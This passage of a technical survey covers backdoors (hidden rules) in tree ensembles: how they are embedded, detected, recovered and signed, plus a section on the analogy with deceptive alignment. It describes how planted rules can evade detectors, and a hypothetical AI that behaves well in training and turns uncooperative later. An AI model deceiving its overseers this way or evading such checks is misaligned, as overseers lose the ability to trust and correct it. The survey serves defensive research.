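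Bachl and colleagues trained a neural network on CIC-IDS-2017 and plotted how strongly it classified flows as attacks against the standard deviation of the time-to-live value. They found a deep dip at certain low values, which was suspicious because this feature should have had almost no influence.

But the plots can also raise false alarms. Both the network and the random forest depended clearly on the average time-to-live value, which makes equally little sense. Nobody had planted this pattern; it arose because attacks and normal traffic had different time-to-live values in the dataset. Bachl and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such a pattern anyway, so finding it is still useful.

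A plot can also miss a rule that applies only in a narrow range of w if the plotted values are too far apart. With a tree, an inspector can avoid this by reading all the thresholds for a feature and testing one value in each interval between them.

Dividing a rule among the trees of a forest makes the peak smaller. In the earlier example with 200 trees and three features, each feature alone switches about 34 trees, so the average share of votes for the target label rises by at most 17 percentage points at the trigger value. That may not change the forest's final label. Plots of two features together would show more, but 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs.

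### Flagging triggered inputs as outliers

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways to recognize triggered inputs by how the trees process them. One uses the forest's confidence:

loss(M, x) = 1 − share of trees that vote for M(x)

The test flags an input if its loss exceeds the average on clean test data by more than a chosen tolerance. Huang and colleagues expect triggered inputs to have a high loss because an attacker changes as little of the model as possible. If 101 of 200 trees vote for the target label, the loss is 0.495. With an average loss of 0.1 on clean data, the test would flag this input at any tolerance below 0.395.

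It would also flag an ordinary digit that is hard to read. It would miss a triggered input if most of the unaltered trees also voted for the target label, but then the forest would probably have given that label without the rule.

The other test checks whether the input's joint path, the combination of the paths it follows in each tree, is unfamiliar. It compares the input with every clean training example that has the same predicted label and calculates the share of trees in which the two follow the same path. If even the highest share is low, the test flags the input.

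A trigger might make a forest of 200 trees classify a handwritten 3 as an 8 by sending it to new leaves in 101 of them. If no clean training image reaches those leaves, the 3 can share a leaf with any given training image in at most 99 trees, or 49.5%. The actual percentage is probably much lower, because in the unaltered trees the image still follows the paths of a 3, while the test compares it only with images that the forest classifies as 8s.

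In Huang and colleagues' experiments, both tests separated triggered inputs from clean ones very well, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a test rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one.

A high value can still mean many false alarms if triggered inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, and a test catches 99% of triggered inputs but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 99 triggered ones and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

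Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, developed almost the same joint-path test, but to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly changed to make an unaltered model misclassify them. To score an input, they find the most similar correctly classified training example with the same predicted label and count the trees in which the two reach different leaves.

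Unfamiliar joint paths are common because a model can have far more possible joint paths than training examples. On a California housing dataset with about 20,600 examples and eight features, a boosted model with only eight trees, each at most five levels deep, had 385,214 possible joint paths. Most of these cannot have occurred in training, so a manipulated input can easily follow one that the training data never covered.

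Across eight datasets and three kinds of ensemble, Devos and colleagues' test detected adversarial examples better than four alternatives, including one based on the model's uncertainty. This supports using joint paths, but they did not try the test on hidden rules.

Both of Huang and colleagues' tests require access to the model's internals. The confidence test needs each tree's vote and some clean test data, while the joint-path test needs the leaf an input reaches in each tree and the clean training data. A customer who hired a training service has all of this, but the buyer of a ready-made model usually lacks the training data. A test in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) needs only the depth at which an input's path ends. None of these tests directly identifies the rule's features and ranges, which take much more work to recover.

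### Hashes, signatures and watermarks

An owner can also check whether a model has changed since an earlier date. The simplest way is to compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and store it in a safe place. The owner can later detect any edit by comparing the stored hash with a new one.

This requires access to the file. In *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models*, Zhao, Lao and Li (2022) consider an owner whose model runs on someone else's server and who can only send inputs and see the predicted labels. They embed a signature in a boosted model, and the owner can check the signature with a few secret inputs, called keys.

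The method searches the trees for inputs whose two highest class scores are nearly equal. It keeps an input as a key if it has at least one relevant leaf that no other key uses. Each key stores one bit. To record a 1, the method changes that leaf's score just enough for the second-placed class to win, and to record a 0, it leaves the score alone. Twenty keys therefore allow about a million signatures. The method needs no training data, and on 20 datasets it changed the predicted label for at most about 0.2% of test inputs.

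The keys are sensitive because their scores are so close that even a small change can reverse the result. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding or removing one to ten rounds of trees. On the five datasets they report, this changed the model's output for 25% to 75% of the keys, so the owner would have noticed every time.

A direct edit was not tested, but it would be harder to notice because it only affects inputs in a narrow range, while adding a round of trees can change the scores of all inputs. If each of 20 keys has a 1% chance of falling in that range, all 20 will miss it about 82% of the time.

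Watermarks, by contrast, are meant to prove who owns a model. To verify the forest watermark by Calzavara and colleagues, a legal authority runs the owner's secret examples through the suspect forest and checks which trees misclassify them. The pattern must match the owner's signature. Calzavara and colleagues assume that a thief does not modify the model, so they make no claim about detecting changes.

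Chung and colleagues designed their watermark for boosted models to survive later training. An intact watermark supports the owner's claim but does not show that the model is unaltered.

None of these methods would reveal a hidden rule that was already in the model when the owner computed the hash or embedded the mark. Zhao and colleagues' procedure, for example, signs whatever trained model it receives, so a model with a hidden rule would get a valid signature and pass every later check as long as nobody changed it. A hash computed at the end of training can therefore reveal that an intruder later edited the file, but not that a training service added the rule before delivering the model.

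## How hard it is to recover the hidden rule

To recover a hidden rule, an inspector has to find its features, their ranges and the target label. Huang and colleagues prove that their version of this problem is NP-complete, while adding a rule takes only polynomial time. They conclude that tree ensembles are much easier to attack than to defend. But the proof covers the worst case, and the rules that their methods add can be much easier to recover.

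### Searching for values that force a label

For a set G of features and a label y, Huang and colleagues look for values bᵢ such that every input obeys

(fᵢ ∈ [bᵢ − ε, bᵢ + ε] for every feature i in G) ⇒ y

They write the model as a logical formula that lists all the joint paths ending in y, and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. This program tries to find values that make a formula true, or to show that none exist, and it can handle formulas with numerical comparisons. The search starts with one feature and, if that fails, continues with another label or a larger set of features.

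The solver returns any rule that holds in the model, including rules that nobody planted. In the unaltered Iris tree, a petal length of 1.5 cm always leads the tree to predict setosa, so a search over single features finds a rule there too. The inspector still has to judge which rules look planted, for example by checking whether any clean data satisfy them.

The recovered rule may also differ from the one the attacker intended. If both edits in the Iris tree test petal width, a petal width of 0.7 cm is enough to make the tree predict versicolor, and the search never reaches sepal width. If both edits test sepal width, the rule depends on both features, but any petal width up to 1.65 cm works with a sepal width of 2.5 cm. In that case, the file doesn't contain the attacker's value of 0.7 cm, so no method can recover it from the tree.

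### From all joint paths to suspicious ones

The formula has one entry per leaf for a single tree and one per joint path for an ensemble. A joint path combines one path from each tree, so each added tree can multiply the number of entries by its number of leaves. Ten trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰ joint paths, or about a billion, and a hundred such trees have up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many joint paths are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, but the rest can still be far too many to list.

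Huang and colleagues therefore use a practical version that starts from suspicious inputs:

1. Flag inputs whose joint paths are unlike those of clean training examples, and list the joint paths they follow.
2. For clean examples x, ask the solver for an altered input x′ that follows one of the listed joint paths and differs from x in at most m features.
3. Record which features changed and their new values.
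4. If one combination of changes is frequent enough, report it as the rule. Otherwise, increase m by one and repeat.

The condition in step 2 is

‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ m and x′ satisfies every test on σ, for some listed joint path σ

where ‖x′ − x‖₀ is the number of features in which the two inputs differ. A solution shows that changing these features moves one example onto a suspicious joint path. Unlike the exact version, it does not prove that the same values force the label for every input.

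Huang and colleagues expect regression trees to be even harder, because the search can't go through a short list of labels. They conjecture that an exact solution is impossible. This conjecture seems too strong, because an ensemble has at most one output value per joint path, so the list of possible outputs is finite, though it may be exponentially long.

### The proof that extraction is NP-complete

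An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Both of Huang and colleagues' embedding methods run in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

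Huang and colleagues prove their theorem by turning 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into an extraction problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables in turn. The tree outputs True as soon as one of them satisfies the clause, so three of its four leaves are True and one is False. For n clauses, the construction adds n − 1 trees that always output False. The forest then has 2n − 1 trees, and the majority vote is True only if all n clause trees output True. With 100 clauses, the forest has 199 trees and a majority is 100 votes.

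An input that the forest labels True is therefore a solution to the formula. Huang and colleagues treat every joint path that ends in True as suspicious and set m to the number of variables, so x′ can differ from x in every feature. A fast extraction method would then also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### Where the hardness comes from

The proof works only if there are a huge number of joint paths and effectively no limit on how many features may change. The following argument, which goes beyond Huang and colleagues' paper, shows what happens without these conditions.

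Suppose the inspector has an explicit list of suspicious joint paths. Each path describes a box, and moving an example into the box requires changing exactly the features whose values lie outside it. A program can count these features without a solver. For 100 joint paths, 60,000 MNIST training images and 784 pixels, that takes about 4.7 billion simple comparisons, which is little work for an ordinary PC.

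This shortcut doesn't work on the 3-SAT forest because the forest has too many joint paths to list. With n clauses, up to 3ⁿ combinations of leaves lead to True, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100 clauses. In practice, the list contains only the joint paths of inputs the inspector has flagged, so it has at most one path per flagged input.

Limiting the number of changed features, m, also makes the practical version solvable in polynomial time. The theorem is stated for a fixed m, but in the proof m grows with the number of variables. If m stays at three, a program can try every choice of three features and every combination of intervals between their thresholds. This search can still be slow, because there are about 80 million ways to choose three of 784 pixels, and with 100 intervals per pixel, each choice has a million combinations.

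The exact version stays hard even when the number of features is limited. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) prove that it is hard to find a set of feature values that guarantees a label in a forest, even if the set has a constant size and every tree is tiny. A hidden rule is such a set. The 3-SAT forest shows why the problem is hard. A rule with no conditions, "the output is always False", holds only if the formula has no solution, so even checking this rule means solving 3-SAT.

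A hidden rule is much easier to recover from a single tree. To check a rule, Ordyniak and colleagues remove every branch that contradicts it and see whether all the remaining leaves have the same label. If the number of features in the rule is fixed, trying all candidates this way takes polynomial time. If the number isn't fixed, finding the smallest rule is probably still hard. An inspector who only wants to see what a single tree does can list its leaves.

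*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single trees with ensembles on three related questions about the label of one given input. The comparison builds on results for single trees in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020).

| Question | One tree | Fixed number of trees | Any number of trees |
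|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features force the label? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How few features must change to flip the label? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that forces the label? | NP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

coNP is the counterpart of NP for claims that a single counterexample can refute, and Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that researchers believe are even harder. The middle column is little help with a typical forest because the time can grow like the number of leaves per tree raised to the number of trees, which is impractically long for 200 trees. Bassan and colleagues find that a few deep trees are easier to analyze than many shallow ones.

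These results cover arbitrary ensembles, whereas hidden rules have a special structure. When Huang and colleagues' methods succeed, more than half of the trees each give the target label to every triggered input. An inspector can therefore test a proposed rule on one tree at a time, using the method for single trees. If a majority of the trees pass, the rule holds for the whole forest. This test is inconclusive for the 3-SAT forest, because only n − 1 of its 2n − 1 trees always output False, one short of a majority.

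With this check, an inspector can recover a rule with a fixed number of features in polynomial time, without any triggered inputs. The inspector tries every choice of features and intervals and keeps the rules that pass in most trees. This would be very slow for MNIST, but the paired thresholds left by direct edits could narrow the search to a few pixels and values. For a boosted model, the inspector could add up the lowest score each tree can still give after the contradictory branches are removed. If the total favors the target label, the rule holds. There seem to be no published experiments with this approach.

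### Solvers on real ensembles

Solvers often handle NP-complete problems well in practice. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) study evasion, the task of finding the smallest change to an input that makes an ensemble give a different label. They also prove hardness by turning each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a tree. In their version, the trees' scores are added. For a formula with n clauses, a leaf scores −n if its clause is unsatisfied and 1 otherwise, so the total is n if all clauses hold and at most −1 if any fails.

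Huang and colleagues point out that extraction adds further constraints, since x′ must follow a given suspicious joint path and differ from x in few features. The path constraint can make the search easier, because it replaces the whole ensemble with a single box in feature space.

Kantchelian and colleagues also avoid listing the joint paths. They describe the ensemble with one yes-or-no variable for each distinct test and one variable for each leaf. The constraints require exactly one active leaf per tree and consistent answers to the tests, so a petal width below 0.65 cm must also be below 0.75 cm. This description grows only in proportion to the size of the model, so the exact version of extraction can avoid its exponentially long formula. The solver may still need exponential time to find an answer.

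Kantchelian and colleagues tried their method on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. One had 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4, and another was a forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. For 100 test images, the solver found the smallest changes that fooled these models. The researchers then trained a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 6 on more than 11 million additional evading examples. After a day on a six-core machine, the solver was still searching for an optimal solution for this model.

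Newer measurements show a similar range. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), checking whether small changes to an input could alter a model's predictions took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. The time grew exponentially with model size, and boosted models seemed easier to check than random forests. Exact extraction could take much longer because it has to cover the entire input space, not just small neighborhoods of known inputs.

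### What the experiments recovered

Huang and colleagues tested the practical version on one rule per dataset, which they added to a forest with each of their two methods. They gave the extraction method 50 clean and 50 triggered samples and allowed at most three features to change. The table compares the planted and recovered rules. The last column shows how often the rule recovered after retraining produced the target label on test inputs.

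| Dataset | Planted conditions | Recovered after direct edit | Recovered after retraining | Success rate after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Sepal width 2.5, petal width 0.7 | Same | Petal width 0.7 | 76.7 |
| Breast cancer | Mean texture 15, area error 50, worst symmetry 0.3 | Same | Area error 50.47 | 51.8 |
| Cod-RNA | f₄ = 0.5, f₇ = 0.6 | Same, plus f₀ = 0.73 | Same, plus f₀ = 0.73 | 100 |
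| MNIST | Three pixels at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 | Same | Same pixels at 0.12, 0.68 and 0.43 | 100 |
| Sensorless | f₂ = 0.7, f₄₅ = 0.13 | Same | f₂ = 0.7 | 86.6 |
| Malware | f₂ = 2,978,096, f₂₆ = 1,643,100 | Same, plus f₃ = 97,830 | f₂ = 1,857,502, f₃ = 97,831, f₂₆ = 993,128 | 100 |

After direct edits, the method found every planted condition with its exact value, and the recovered rules worked on all test inputs. On Cod-RNA and the malware data, the rules also included one unnecessary feature. An inspector could remove the features one at a time and check whether the rule still works, as Ordyniak and colleagues do to shorten rules for single trees. For Sensorless, the published tables list the planted label as class 5 and the recovered label as class 2. This is probably a misprint or a difference in numbering, since the recovered rule worked every time.

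The results after retraining are less consistent. On the breast cancer data, the recovered rule includes one of three features and works 51.8% of the time. Random rules produced their target label 47.5% of the time in the unaltered breast cancer forests, so an inspector would have little reason to think this rule was planted. On the malware data, two recovered values are almost 40% lower than the planted ones, yet the rule always works. Like the retrained Iris tree, this forest probably learned wider ranges than the attacker intended.

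The next table shows how long recovery took, both in seconds and as a multiple of the average time to add one random rule to a forest.

| Dataset | Recovery time, direct edit | Ratio to editing time | Recovery time, retraining | Ratio to retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 19.4 | 346 | 5.3 | 45 |
| Breast cancer | 507 | 909 | 439 | 288 |
| Cod-RNA | 1,637 | 33 | 1,276 | 3.3 |
| MNIST | 31,251 | 17 | 23,144 | 1.5 |
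| Sensorless | 1,803 | 10 | 1,741 | 1.7 |
| Malware | 13,378 | 27 | 12,065 | 9.4 |

Recovery always took longer than embedding, as Huang and colleagues emphasize. But the largest ratios come from the two smallest datasets, where embedding a rule took at most about 1.5 seconds. On MNIST and Sensorless, recovery took less than twice as long as retraining. The slowest recovery, from a directly edited MNIST forest, took under nine hours. The datasets differ in too many ways to show how the time grows with the number of trees, but these figures give no evidence of an exponential gap between recovery and embedding.

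The experiment also made the inspector's task easier because half of the samples carried the trigger. The method reports the most frequent combination of changes, and with so many triggered samples, that combination can easily come from the hidden rule. An inspector who receives a model before anyone has used the trigger may have no triggered samples. The flagged inputs would then be unusual but clean, and the solver would return changes unrelated to the rule.

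Even a few triggered inputs captured while the model is in use might not be enough to recover the rule. A joint path through 200 trees can test many pixels, so an unrelated digit would probably need more than three pixel changes to follow the same path. The method should work best if the data also contain the clean original of a triggered image, which an inspector is unlikely to have.

### Hardness and stealth

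As evidence that their rules are stealthy, Huang and colleagues point out that embedding a rule takes polynomial time, while extracting one is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can quickly solve every extraction problem of this form, so a vendor can't promise a fast scanner that recovers every possible rule from every possible ensemble.

Whether a planted rule stays hidden depends on how hard it is to analyze the ensembles an attacker actually produces. The 3-SAT construction shows only that some forests are hard to analyze, not that typical forests with a planted rule are. A directly edited rule with few features has a simple structure that an inspector can exploit. In the experiments, the solver recovered all six such rules with at most one superfluous condition.

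An inspector may not need to recover the rule, since a single empty leaf can be reason enough to reject a model. Recovery matters more when the owner wants to keep using the model or find out which past inputs carried the trigger. The least certain case is a retrained forest inspected without the training data or any triggered inputs. The experiments did not cover this case, and the theorem doesn't settle whether such a forest is hard to analyze.

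## Detecting the trigger when an input arrives

The user of a suspect tree can try to recognize triggered inputs as they arrive and refuse to classify them, without recovering the hidden rule. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu prove that detecting these inputs can take very little computation for a single tree with yes/no features. The user flags any input that ends in an unusually deep leaf.

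### The detection game

Christiano and colleagues define detection as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original model M from a known class, such as all trees with at most 1,000 leaves.
2. A random draw from this distribution gives an input t, the trigger.
3. The attacker sees t and chooses an altered model M′ from the same class. The two models must give t different labels, and they may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
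4. With equal probability, the defender receives either M and a new random input, or M′ and t, and must decide which.

The limit ε applies to P(R), the size of the disagreement region, not to the change in accuracy. The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender can read the whole model and run random inputs through it, but never has both models to compare.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) points out that the attacker in this game chooses the altered model directly instead of influencing it through training data, so the game is closer to the direct edit than to retraining. The game's trigger, t, is a single complete input. A hidden rule covers many inputs, but any triggered input whose label the rule changes can serve as t.

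A defender with unlimited computing time can win this game for any class of models if ε is small enough. How small depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. The defender uses the suspect model to label a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably misses R, and then predicts the label of the input being checked from that labeled sample. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions differ from the model's output. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, samples of 200,000 inputs give the defender at least a 98.5% chance of winning.

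The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. A fast learning algorithm can replace it where one exists, but the defender still has to learn a new model to check the old one. The test for decision trees doesn't require learning a new model.

### The depth test

The theorem assumes that every feature is yes or no and that all combinations are equally likely. The depth of a leaf is the number of different features on its path. For a tree with at most s leaves and an acceptable error probability δ, the defender flags an input if its leaf has a depth d with

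1/2^d ≤ δ/s

If ε is less than δ²/s², the defender is right with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has four steps:

1. A leaf at depth d receives a share 1/2^d of all inputs, because its path fixes d features and each has an even chance of matching.
2. Call a leaf rare if its share is at most δ/s. The tree has at most s leaves, so its rare leaves together receive at most s × δ/s = δ of all inputs. The defender therefore flags an ordinary input with probability at most δ.
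3. The attacker chooses M before the random draw of t, so t is an ordinary input for M. With probability at least 1 − δ, it reaches a leaf of M that is not rare.
4. Suppose t reaches a leaf at depth d in M and a leaf at depth d′ in M′. M gives every input in the first leaf the same label as t, and M′ does the same in the second. The models disagree on t, so they disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Together, the two paths fix at most d + d′ features, which gives the key inequality:

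1/2^(d + d′) ≤ share of inputs that reach both leaves ≤ ε

If the leaf in M is not rare, then 1/2^d is more than δ/s. Dividing ε by 1/2^d shows that 1/2^d′ is less than ε × s/δ, which is less than δ/s. The leaf in M′ is therefore rare, so the defender flags t.

For example, in trees with up to 1,000 leaves and an error probability of 0.1, a leaf is rare if it receives at most one input in 10,000. A leaf at depth 13 receives one in 8,192 and a leaf at depth 14 receives one in 16,384, so the defender flags inputs that reach a leaf at depth 14 or more. The guarantee covers changes that affect less than one input in 100 million, so the two depths must add up to at least 27, since 2²⁶ is about 67 million and 2²⁷ is about 134 million.

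| Depth of the trigger's leaf in the original tree | Smallest possible depth in the altered tree | Certain to be flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | Yes |
| 10 | 17 | Yes |
| 13 | 14 | Yes |
| 14 | 13 | No |
| 20 | 7 | No |

The cases in the last two rows are unlikely. Even if all 1,000 leaves were at depth 14, they would receive only 6.1% of inputs, so a random trigger reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree at most 6.1% of the time. For the same reason, false alarms occur on at most 6.1% of inputs. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves produces no false alarms, because no path tests more than ten features.

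An accuracy check on 10,000 random inputs would almost never reveal such a small change. The depth test needs no test data, training data or copy of the original tree, and it takes about as long as classifying the input.

However, its guarantee covers only changes that affect less than one input in 100 million. With fewer than 27 yes/no features, even a change that affects a single input exceeds that limit. Lowering the error probability to 0.01 raises the depth threshold to 17 and reduces the limit to one input in 10 billion.

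### Why the trigger must be random

If attackers could choose the trigger freely, they could take any two models that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the models differ. Either model could then be the original, so the defender could not tell which one was altered. Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry because the draw comes after the choice of M and before the choice of M′.

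Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the defender could do no better than guess if the attacker saw the trigger t before choosing M. Each model outputs 1 for a single special input and 0 for everything else. The attacker chooses the M whose special input is t, and an M′ whose special input is a different one picked at random, so M′ outputs 0 at t. The two models disagree on only two inputs. Whether the defender receives M or M′, it sees a model with a random special input, together with an unrelated random input.

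A tree for one of these models needs a very deep leaf for its special input t. With 30 features, t reaches a leaf at depth 30 in M but can reach one at depth 1 in M′. The key inequality still holds, but the deep leaf is now in M, which the defender doesn't have.

The same problem could arise if an intruder removed a fraud detection tree's branch for one rare kind of fraud. Those cases would then fall into a large leaf with ordinary payments, so neither the depth test nor a search for empty leaves would detect the change. Comparing the tree with a trusted copy would reveal the missing branch.

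### When the rule is an addition

Christiano and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar tests would work for other models whose output is constant within regions, perhaps even when the data are not uniform. The extensions below to added rules, numeric features and forests are not in their paper.

Someone who adds a hidden rule chooses the trigger deliberately, which the game forbids. But the proof uses randomness only in its third step, to show that the trigger's original leaf is probably not rare. For a direct edit, a simpler argument avoids that step.

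Under the published conditions, Huang and colleagues' algorithm expands a node only if no path through it has the target label. Every input that reaches the new leaf therefore changes label, so the whole leaf lies inside the disagreement region R. The leaf's mass, the share of clean inputs that reach it, can't exceed P(R), the share that fall in R. This holds for any trigger and any data distribution.

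The second step of the proof also holds for any distribution, because s leaves with a mass of at most δ/s each together hold at most δ of the data. If P(R) is at most δ/s, a defender who flags inputs in such leaves will catch every triggered input whose label a direct edit has changed. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.1, this condition allows changes that affect up to one clean input in 10,000, while the original theorem allows up to one in 100 million.

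The guarantee weakens if the algorithm also expands nodes above leaves that already have the target label, as it probably did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The new leaf then also receives inputs whose label doesn't change, so its mass can exceed P(R). Unchanged accuracy isn't enough for the guarantee, because it doesn't limit P(R).

### Numeric features and leaf mass

With uniform yes/no features, each test at most halves the share of inputs that continue down a branch, so a leaf that receives one input in a million must be about 20 tests deep. Two tests on a numeric feature can isolate an equally small share. If the feature is uniform between 0 and 1, the tests only need to select a range 0.000001 wide.

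Depth can fail badly as a way to detect the trigger in the Iris tree. If the edit on path 1 tests petal width, the new versicolor leaf is three tests from the root. A depth threshold that flagged this leaf would also flag all 100 versicolors and virginicas in the dataset, because their paths have at least three tests.

In some tree models, unusual inputs have the shortest paths. One example is the isolation forest, which Devos and colleagues compared with their own detector. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features. Outliers separate from the rest after a few splits, so the forest flags inputs with short paths.

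Leaf mass works better because it measures rarity directly. In the edited Iris tree, which has 12 leaves, δ = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.83%, or 1.25 of the 150 flowers. The defender therefore flags any input that reaches a leaf with at most one flower. If both edits test petal width, the two new leaves are empty. The test then flags two ordinary flowers, each the only one in its leaf, for a false alarm rate of 1.3%. If all 150 flowers have the trigger values, the test flags the 96 whose labels the rule changes.

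Measuring leaf mass requires clean data, unlike the original depth test. By the rule of three, if none of about 30,000 clean inputs reach a given leaf, we can say with 95% confidence that its mass is below one in 10,000. The inspector's search for empty leaves and leaf-usage pruning both use the same information before deployment. Flagging inputs on arrival leaves the model unchanged, so rare but legitimate cases can go to a person for review.

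### Where leaf mass fails

For an arbitrary change to a tree, a low P(R) does not guarantee that triggered inputs reach a rare leaf. The key inequality relies on independent features. If two leaves each receive a third of all inputs and some input can reach both, then at least a ninth of all inputs reach both when the yes/no features are independent. Correlated features can make this overlap far smaller.

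This happens in the retrained Iris tree. A setosa with its petal width changed to 0.7 cm reaches a versicolor leaf that holds 47 of the 150 clean flowers, and its leaf in the original tree held 50. If membership in the two leaves were independent, about 16 flowers would fall in both. None do, because no flower in the dataset has petals that short and that wide. The leaf-mass test would therefore miss all 50 triggered setosas. It would still flag the 46 triggered flowers with petals longer than 4.95 cm, which reach an empty leaf.

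Numeric features can cause the same problem even when they are independent. If someone moves a threshold on a uniform feature from 0.5 to 0.501, only the one input in a thousand that falls between the two values changes label. Those inputs look ordinary, and the leaf on each side of the threshold still holds about half the data.

### From one tree to a forest

Christiano and colleagues do not prove a theorem for forests. There are too many joint paths for the obvious extension, which would treat each one as a leaf of one large tree. Devos and colleagues' eight-tree housing model has 385,214 joint paths, so with δ = 0.1 a path would count as rare if it received at most one input in 3.9 million. Confirming that one path is this rare would take nearly 12 million clean inputs, far more than the dataset holds.

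Counting the trees in which an input reaches a rare leaf is more practical. Suppose a forest has 200 trees with at most 1,000 leaves each, and a leaf is rare if it receives at most one clean input in 20,000. The rare leaves of each tree together receive at most 5% of clean inputs, so a clean input reaches a rare leaf in at most ten trees on average. At most 10% of clean inputs can reach rare leaves in 100 or more trees, since the average would otherwise exceed ten.

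After a direct edit, a triggered input can reach new leaves in up to 101 trees. Flagging inputs that reach rare leaves in at least 100 trees would catch it if all the new leaves are rare and none of the altered trees already gave this input the target label. Neither condition is certain. Each edit tests only one of the rule's features, so if 1% of clean inputs match that feature, the new leaf can be up to 200 times too common to count as rare. This can happen even when the whole forest's disagreement region is small, because changing the label in one tree often leaves the vote unchanged.

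A rare event can therefore arise from a combination of common ones. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for Boolean formulas, which combine yes/no inputs through "and" and "or" gates. In an example by Thomas Read, an altered formula disagrees with the original on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate of the altered formula still receives each possible pattern with probability at least 1/8. Checking the gates one by one reveals nothing unusual, but rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never true.

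The joint-path test by Devos and colleagues measures how far an input's combination of paths is from those of known examples, rather than how often the combination occurs. It took less than a millisecond per input on all eight of their datasets, so it is fast enough to run as inputs arrive. It worked almost as well with much smaller sets of known examples. Someone still has to choose the distance at which to flag an input, which Devos and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in practice.

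### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Concern about deceptive alignment in advanced AI motivates the game's study of backdoors. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines deceptive alignment as the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Such a system would resemble a model with a backdoor, because it would differ from a cooperative system only on inputs that are rare in training. In the game, the original model stands for the cooperative system, the altered model for the deceptive one, and the trigger for an input that sets off the bad behavior.

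The paper points out that this analogy is flawed, because chance selects the trigger in the game, whereas a deceptive system's bad behavior would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. Defenses that learn a new model from random samples may exploit this difference. They work in the game because the samples probably miss a random trigger, but a new model trained to replace a deceptive system could develop the same deception.

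The authors find the depth test more promising in this respect because it examines how the model reaches its output. They call such defenses mechanistic and say few examples exist. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about the paper, Hilton (2024) also suggests looking at the training data and at the model during training to see when the bad behavior first appears.

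## How this compares with backdoors in neural networks

A neural network passes an input's features through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and sends the result on. Attackers can add backdoors to networks in the same two ways as to trees, by putting triggered examples into the training data or by changing the finished model. But a network has no paths or leaves that could hold a separate rule, so the attacker has to fit the backdoor into weights that ordinary inputs also use.

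### Where the rule sits and how exact it is

A direct edit adds two tests and a leaf to a tree, and it can affect only inputs that reach those tests. In a neural network, every input passes through every layer. The intrusion detector that Bachl and colleagues trained alongside their random forest has five layers of 512 neurons, with more than a million weights between them. An inspector could not tell from reading these weights one by one which features trigger a backdoor or which label it forces.

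A tree can also set the range of a rule exactly, because a threshold can separate any two gray levels, however close. The output of a typical network changes continuously, so the network needs a steep slope to separate close levels. For a signal to rise from 0 to 1 while a gray level rises by 0.01, the weights must together multiply the change by 100. With smaller weights, the signal rises more gradually, and inputs that nearly match the trigger get part of its effect.

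Whoever edits a tree can also prove that the rule always works. Researchers usually measure a network backdoor's success rate on test inputs, because verifying a network's behavior on all inputs is NP-hard. Verifying forests is also hard in general, but a program can check a directly edited rule one tree at a time.

### Editing weights by hand

The closest counterpart to the direct edit is the method Hong, Carlini and Kurakin describe in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They changed the weights of trained image classifiers without further training, so that a small pattern in the image activates neurons that raise the target class's score. They needed 50 to 250 sample images to choose the changes, whereas the direct edit to a tree needs no data.

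The table compares their result for a white square on MNIST digits with the direct edits by Huang and colleagues.

| Model for MNIST | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Triggered inputs with target label (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 88.1 | 88.0 | 100 | 18 seconds |
| Forest of 200 trees | 94.3 | 94.3 | 100 | About half an hour |
| Fully connected network | 97 | 95 | 100 | A few minutes |

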